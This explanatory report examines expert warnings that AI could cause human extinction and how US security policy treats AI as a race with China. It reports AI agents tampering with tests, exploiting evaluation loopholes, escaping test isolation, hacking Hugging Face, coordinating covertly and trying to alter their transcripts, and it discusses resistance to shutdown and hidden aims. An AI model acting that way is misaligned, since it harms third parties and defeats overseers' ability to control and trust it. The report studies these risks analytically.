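# Expert warnings of human extinction from AI and US national security policy

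## What do the warnings say, and who in Washington would have to act?

Since 2023, leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Over the same period, the US government has come to treat AI as a central matter of national security, but mostly because it wants American AI to stay ahead of China's. Officials who fear a foreign rival will tend to want faster development, while those who fear losing control of AI systems will tend to want slower development, or at least more checks on it.

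### How the technology works

The warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text, code and images instead of writing them rule by rule. Training adjusts the model's weights (many billions of numbers) until the model predicts its training material well. Further training rewards the responses that raters prefer. Given software tools and a goal that takes many steps, the finished model becomes an agent, which can write and run programs or send messages with little supervision.

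*Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, lists three ingredients of a frontier AI system: algorithms, data and computing power. Computing power comes from specialised chips in very large data centres, so a government can count it or stop it at a border more easily than algorithms or data.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The training method makes this difficult. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to write correct programs or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same reward. Nobody can yet tell which it has learned by inspecting the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls alignment an open scientific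 problem. It also found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes a good test result weaker evidence than it used to be.

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. One route to it would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation took less time to develop than the last, capabilities could grow faster than anyone could test them. This process might also stall for lack of data or energy. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems speed up AI research.

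### The argument for extinction, step by step

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the AI field is trying to build systems far smarter than all humans and does not know how to do so safely. A system that outperforms people at research, persuasion, hacking and planning could also outperform the people who supervise it.

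The next claim is that such a system's goals may differ from the intended ones, for the reasons that make alignment hard. The danger lies in how the system would pursue a mistaken goal. Whatever a capable system is trying to achieve, it will do better with more money and computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off. A very wide range of goals would therefore give it a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists classes this as conceptual support, meaning that it comes from reasoning about goal-directed agents rather than observing them.

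The third step is that people give the system access to real resources. The earlier steps would matter little if it could only talk. Bengio and colleagues point to three features of a system's surroundings: how critical the processes it touches are, what channels it has to the outside world, and which actions it has permission to take. A customer-service chatbot ranks low on all three. An agent with access to a cloud-computing provider could create new computing resources or copy model weights out. Companies grant such permissions because they are useful, and competition gives them a reason to skimp on limits that take time and money.

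The fourth step is that people cannot notice and repair the failure as they would in ordinary engineering. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a lawyers' summary of the Bengio review, lists the abilities that would cause this: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting attempts at shutdown. In the resulting loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

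Short versions of the argument often leave out the step from loss of control to extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control would not always end in extinction, since people might survive with little say in how the world is run. Those who predict extinction answer that a system indifferent to people would have two reasons to remove them. Humans might switch it off or build a rival to it, and they use land and energy that it could put to other purposes. This step has the least evidence behind it, and it is hard to see what direct evidence anyone could collect beforehand.

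People who reject the conclusion do so at different points. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps. The "mirage" camp denies the first step, arguing that today's systems are limited, will stay limited, and owe their reputation to hype. The "normal technology" camp expects AI to matter as steam and electricity did, but to spread over decades through institutions that keep people in charge of oversight, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Only the "autonomous power" camp treats the whole chain as a real possibility. Some of its members think the chance is low but still rank the problem near the top because of what is at stake. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is not in that camp. TVW reports that he considers the takeover risk overblown and centralised control of AI the bigger danger.

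Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeats this judgement but cites the February review for it, so it is not an independent assessment. In July, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). That incident falls well short of the scenario above, since people regained control, but it suggests the February judgement may be out of date.

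### Loss of control, misuse and war

The term "AI risk" often also covers two other dangers, misuse and war, in which any hostile intent is human. Misuse means that a person uses a system that works exactly as asked, for instance to find flaws in a bank's software or to develop a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The danger of war is that a commander may trust a faulty warning system, or that AI on both sides may leave so little time for decisions that people lose control of a crisis between nuclear powers.

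These categories sometimes overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts as loss of control some cases in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, and others in which AI systems gain economic and governmental influence so gradually that no single event marks the change. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without being told to also does the same damage as a hacker's tool.

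Still, much policy depends on this distinction. Having the better model is a defence against an adversary with a powerful one, but not against loss of control, because a system that its makers cannot control is dangerous whichever country built it. Much official language concerns the adversary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging attack vector. The Justice Department's new AI task force, which the law firm Bracewell analyses in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), has the job of countering misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. An official can take these threats seriously without having a policy on loss of control.

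### Who holds which power

National security policy covers defence, intelligence, export controls on sensitive goods, relations with rival states, and any domestic rule that the government justifies on security grounds. It excludes copyright, schooling and most employment questions. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), so authority over frontier models is spread among offices that Congress created for other purposes.

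The president can direct every federal agency by executive order, but an order binds a private company only where a statute already gives the president that power. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The National Security Council includes the president, the secretaries of state and defence, and other senior officials. Its staff, under the national security adviser, coordinates the agencies but cannot regulate a company. The adviser also helps write AI policy. An order Trump issued in January 2025, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, assigned that work to the adviser and two other White House officials, with the stated goal of American "dominance" in AI.

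The Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, buys AI systems and decides how the armed forces use them. Its contracts give it influence over suppliers, but it has no general authority over what a company trains or sells to the public.

The Director of National Intelligence heads the US intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. The director ordinarily informs the president, for example about China's progress in AI, and leaves the response to others. Jay Clayton, who took the office in August 2026, gained a second role in October, when Trump put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the group has 120 days to produce a study of AI's risks and opportunities and of the federal role. The new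 role means that everyone involved will hear Clayton's views, but it does not by itself give him legal power over AI developers.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse a licence to export advanced chips. This is probably the government's strongest legal power over AI, though it applies to foreign buyers and not to American laboratories. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot block a release. The June 2026 order did not change this. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* quotes the order's statement that it authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

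Only Congress can create new legal duties for developers where no existing statute applies. Its most dependable way to do so is through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which directs defence policy. Because Congress passes it every year, members attach measures that would fail as separate bills. The legal definition of AI became law this way. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* traces it to one division of Public Law 116-283, the NDAA for fiscal 2021.

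### Why this is unlike nuclear weapons

Politicians and researchers compare AI to the atomic bomb. The US government paid for the first bombs and ran the project in secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material government property, and the president could order fewer bombs.

Companies and universities developed frontier AI, largely in the open, and private investors fund it because they expect customers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. The government also has a large programme of its own. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an effort to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data in one research platform, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, quoted by ExecutiveGov, invoked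 the Manhattan Project when he presented it. But the programme aims to speed up scientific discovery, and the models that the warnings are about belong to firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Officials depend on developers to tell them what a new model can do, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold that information. A limit on frontier models would also restrict a product that programmers, hospitals and the armed forces already use, so it would disadvantage them immediately. Compliance is also harder to verify than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but a thief can copy a model's weights like any other file, and no accepted measurement shows how dangerous a given model is. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, which is one reason US policy relies so heavily on export controls.

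### "Super Intelligence" in official texts

Since 29 September 2026 federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that existing law gives to the old one. The term therefore covers even a spam filter, because the legal definition, as summarised on Mondaq, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

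The Air Force's materiel command has a "data and super intelligence officer" who, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, is concerned with data quality and staff training. Clayton's "Super Intelligence Force" also deals with all kinds of AI. A federal document that promises American leadership in "Super Intelligence" may be referring to office software, rather than the hypothetical systems far exceeding human ability that researchers mean when they call for a halt to superintelligence.

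## What evidence supports the extinction warnings, and how far do experts disagree?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement gives no reasons, probability or date, so a signature shows only that the signer took the possibility seriously.

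In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but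 were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he criticised the companies' safety work as too weak for the pressure around it, not as fake.

The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), but Coxon offered no new technical result. The replies from other researchers are more informative. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*. He thinks the risk from current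 models is low, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. He worries that companies will hand AI development over to AI.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers can nudge models towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. He added that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make models good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He also said that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

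Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, later headed safety at CAISI, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board the day after Coxon resigned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*, he argues that reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise reward, which could give an agent a motive to gather resources, undermine human control and hide what it is doing. He adds that automated research could then increase the danger from such failures faster than people learn to prevent them. Christiano wrote that "most people could die", which is a weaker claim than extinction. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports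 that by November he saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had neither committed Meta to slowing down nor asked the government to intervene.

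Many of these people see models before the public does, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they are not a random sample of experts. The Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a mission to develop AI without catastrophe and attracted employees who shared it. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had joined with no opinion about the risk.

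### Could AI research speed itself up?

Most of the recent warnings depend on recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines whether such self-improvement could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

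The evidence includes AI companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Current systems still cheat on some tasks, misrepresent their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Even so, a tentative extrapolation suggests that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

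Automation alone would not produce an explosion, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues account for this growing difficulty with a number, r, the returns to research effort. If AI did all the research, every improvement in software would also enlarge the research workforce. Progress would then slow if r were below 1, continue at a steady rate if r were exactly 1, and accelerate for as long as r stayed above 1. The paper uses historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

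Several things could prevent or slow an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and nobody knows whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

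Their evidence supports the claim that people might have very little time to find and correct a misaligned system. They offer much less evidence on whether the system would be misaligned, and they mention extinction only as the most extreme possible result of losing control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best concrete evidence comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cyber evaluations to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in at the time.

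METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were mainly trying to figure out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

Other developers had similar problems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing.

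These incidents are good evidence for part of the extinction argument. Agents sought information about their score in ways nobody intended, much as a coding agent might tamper with its tests. They also escaped the isolation meant to contain them, and the people in charge noticed late. This counts as a temporary loss of control over particular systems, and it involved real computers and a real victim.

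This is still very far from extinction. OpenAI had set these agents hacking tasks, so some of the aggression was part of the assignment, but targeting a real company was not. Nothing in Chan and colleagues' account suggests that the agents planned to outlast the test or harm anyone. OpenAI also contained them afterwards, whereas the extinction argument depends on a system that people cannot contain.

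Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may well be right, but agents can be dangerous without volition. An agent that conceals its actions because training rewarded concealment is just as hard to supervise whether or not it "wants" anything. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* saw the incidents as a reason for tighter oversight rather than panic, which is sensible advice in either case.

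### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which was sent to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. The survey asked some respondents how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Others, chosen at random, saw a version that specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, or one that added a limit of 100 years.

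| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Any future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. The median estimate doubled when the question named loss of control of AI as the cause, but extinction from that one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Perhaps respondents find a concrete story easier to believe. The means are also far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

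Wording had an even larger effect on the predicted dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events.

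About 68% of respondents thought that superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

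AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports 19,874 invitations, a 10% response rate and 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The median answer to the basic question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was, because a fairly small increase in the share of respondents answering about 10% or more can move the median from 5% to 10%. That share was already between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and was 51% across all the wordings by late 2024.

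Public accounts often present researchers' estimates as the chance of extinction alone, although the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. For example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all".

Low response rates may also bias the results, since worried researchers may be keener to answer. Scientific American criticized the survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood the method and underestimate how robust it is. The bias could also run the other way, because staff at frontier companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

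Estimates of extinction risk depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the basic question before the talks began, and their median fell in the 40–60% range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. People who worry about extinction can take this to mean that the typical researcher has not considered the argument. A sceptic can answer that the people who study the argument most are those who already found it convincing. Grace and colleagues found higher estimates among people who had thought more about AI risk, which fits both explanations.

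Other polls suggest that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers, "our survey suggests not". In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 38% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, although more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the probability at 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number.

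### What "10 per cent" means

Public estimates of the risk often measure different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes besides extinction, as could Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

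Hubinger's estimate is a much stronger claim than the 10% median answer to the AI Impacts survey's loss-of-control question, though Nolan describes the two figures as close. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying within a decade at more than 10%, while the survey question had no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment.

Some studies set an even lower bar for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to produce catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counted 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, and its median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. An earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%,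 according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Each of these estimates expresses how strongly someone believes something. It is not calculated from past cases, as an insurer's probability would be, because there is no record of past superintelligences to count. An estimate can still show whether a person thinks AI deserves more attention than, say, an asteroid, but it is very hard to test. A safe decade would not refute Hubinger's estimate of slightly more than 10%, and an extinction would leave nobody to check it.

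### The sceptics and the replies to them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes expert opinion on loss of control as divided and gives no probability of its own. Some experts think such scenarios are implausible, some think they are likely, and others consider them unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose work gave the "normal technology" camp its name, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability from a record of similar events or from a theory that has proved reliable, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no sign that AI researchers have special knowledge that would make their judgement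 on this question trustworthy.

This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement. It does not show that the true risk is low, since it applies equally to an estimate of 0.1%. Governments also prepare for wars whose probability nobody can calculate. The argument about alignment and the evidence from Hugging Face do not depend on any published estimate, although without a number it is harder to say how large a response they justify.

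Yann LeCun fears centralised control of AI more than a takeover by it because AI, as TVW quotes him, "will mediate all of our information diet". A few companies or governments could decide what everyone else reads. Chan and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company but a favoured one. Fears of takeover and of centralised control can both be justified, but restricting frontier AI to a handful of supervised laboratories might make loss of control less likely while creating the concentration LeCun describes.

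According to TVW, other critics argue that talk of doomsday distracts from harm that AI is already doing, and could produce rules that favour large companies over small ones. Researchers seem able to worry about both present harm and extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of the same people gave extinction a chance of 5% or more. It is less certain that politicians can attend to both. The worry about large companies is easier to support, because rich companies can usually meet expensive safety rules more easily.

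A related charge is that the warnings are marketing. Critics quoted by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations, and Hubinger's post did appear shortly before an expected Anthropic share offering. But the charge fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned before any of his equity vested, and Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, adds that he was two months short of the vesting date. The charge also does not explain Bengio's warnings, since he works at a university and a non-profit. It applies better to company leaders, who say the technology could be catastrophic but keep building it. Marks attributes this to commercial incentives and to a belief that less responsible rivals would carry on without them, and leaders could have both motives and still sincerely fear the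 technology.

In a 2025 study, RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, examined whether AI could physically kill everyone. It started from the hypothesis that no describable scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one involving nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so killing nearly everyone would still leave survivors who might recover. Nuclear weapons looked insufficient to cause extinction, but an engineered disease or the mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases was harder to dismiss.

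RAND researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that aim, gain access to important physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep running after its human maintainers had died. They could not show that any scenario would definitely lead to extinction, nor could they rule it out. Those who expect extinction would dispute the first requirement, because they argue that indifference to people is enough. They would also say that human analysts cannot list the methods available to something much smarter than they are. That may be true, but it makes their claim almost impossible to check in advance. RAND's requirements can at least be checked, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face met at most a small part of them.

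## Why does US strategy treat AI as a race with China?

American officials were calling AI a contest with China before most of the extinction warnings appeared. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 15 technologists, executives and security experts, sent Congress its final report. Its chair, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, the former defence official Robert Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" and called China an "AI peer in many areas". Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) quotes the panel's forecast that China could overtake the United States within a decade on current trends.

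The panel wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready to use AI by 2025, $40 billion for federal AI research, and more domestic chip factories. It did not want a complete break with China. Klein, in the South China Morning Post, quotes its view that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research". Its members included executives of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, who could expect their companies to receive some of the new federal money.

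### From chip controls to "whoever wins"

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the restrictions by citing China's use of such chips for weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced the broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) connects the rules to that aim. If the lead itself is the goal, almost any Chinese progress in computing is a security problem. Biden's 2023 order and his 2024 national security memorandum on AI combined the goal of keeping a lead with safety testing.

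The goal became much more specific in November 2024, when *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and ThePrint describes it as known for hawkish proposals. AGI usually means AI that matches humans at most mental work, but the commission defines it as AI that surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. The commission also proposed multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority label, which obliges suppliers to fill orders with that label first.

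Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, whether he had considered that people might lose control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". His preference for US ownership does not address whether anyone could control the system. A year later, the commission's top recommendation concerned how separate agencies handle national security priorities, according to Breaking Defense (2025), though it also asked for changes to the export controls on AI chips.

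Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump issued the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not mention China. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

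The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best and, by its own figures, cost far less. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes how lobbyists used this. In March Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, wrote to the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for less regulation. He may well have been right about the lead, but OpenAI also stood to gain from less regulation.

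The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Asia Times quotes the plan as arguing that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and as comparing the competition to the space race. The comparison is imperfect because the space race had a fixed goal, landing on the moon, while a country with the largest AI industry one year can lose that position the next. According to TIME, the plan acknowledges that frontier systems are "poorly understood" but does not mention AGI or the risk of losing control of superhuman AI.

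By July 2026 Trump had reduced the argument to one sentence, saying at an event about electricity for data centres that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period," according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). He used a shorter version when he dismissed calls from company heads to slow down, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*.

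Officials have used the word "race" for at least three contests, and a country could win one and lose another. The contests are to adopt AI throughout government and industry, to sell the technology that the rest of the world depends on, and to develop AGI first.

### The case for being first

The simplest argument is military. AI can help find targets, plan supplies, guide drones and discover flaws in software, so a country with much better AI could fight faster and break into more of an enemy's systems. Schmidt and Work argued that the United States could not defend itself against AI-enabled attacks without AI of its own. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in March 2026 that the leading nation in AI would become the leading military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. Some officials imagine an AI system that could disable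 an adversary's nuclear arsenal. If that were possible, the country in second place could lose its ability to deter an attack.

Another argument for treating AI as a race is economic. A country whose companies supply the world's AI collects the revenue, attracts the best engineers and can cut off customers in a crisis. Wealth also pays for weapons, so the argument is partly about security.

The third argument concerns what the winner would do with its power. In Paris, Vance accused hostile states of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech", according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Schmidt and Work called China's use of AI at home a "chilling precedent". A government with enough AI would need fewer police officers, censors and soldiers to stay in power, so it would have less to fear if they refused orders. If it also led the world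 in AI, it could export or impose that model of government. This is a good reason not to want the Chinese Communist Party to win, but a weaker reason to trust any American winner, since an American company or president could misuse the same tools.

These three arguments would justify staying ahead in most important technologies. The belief that AI is different depends on recursive self-improvement. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when AI systems take over AI research and make it ten times faster. By the time China reached the same point, American laboratories would have done five years' worth of research at the old pace. The American lead might then include far better weapons and cyber tools, rather than just slightly better chatbots.

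Even so, the lead would not automatically become permanent. Once China reached the threshold, its research would speed up too, so it would still be six months behind. The United States would have to use those six months to stop China from catching up, through sabotage, threats or an economic advantage so large that China could not compete. It would also have to stop China from stealing the model's weights.

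James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI could provide a decisive military advantage. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A disarming first strike would have to destroy nearly every enemy nuclear weapon at the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep critical computers off any network. Fearon therefore expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to each other, so even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade one. This seems right for AI that is only somewhat better than human planners. It is harder to say for a superintelligence, although the inability to test the attack would still be a problem.

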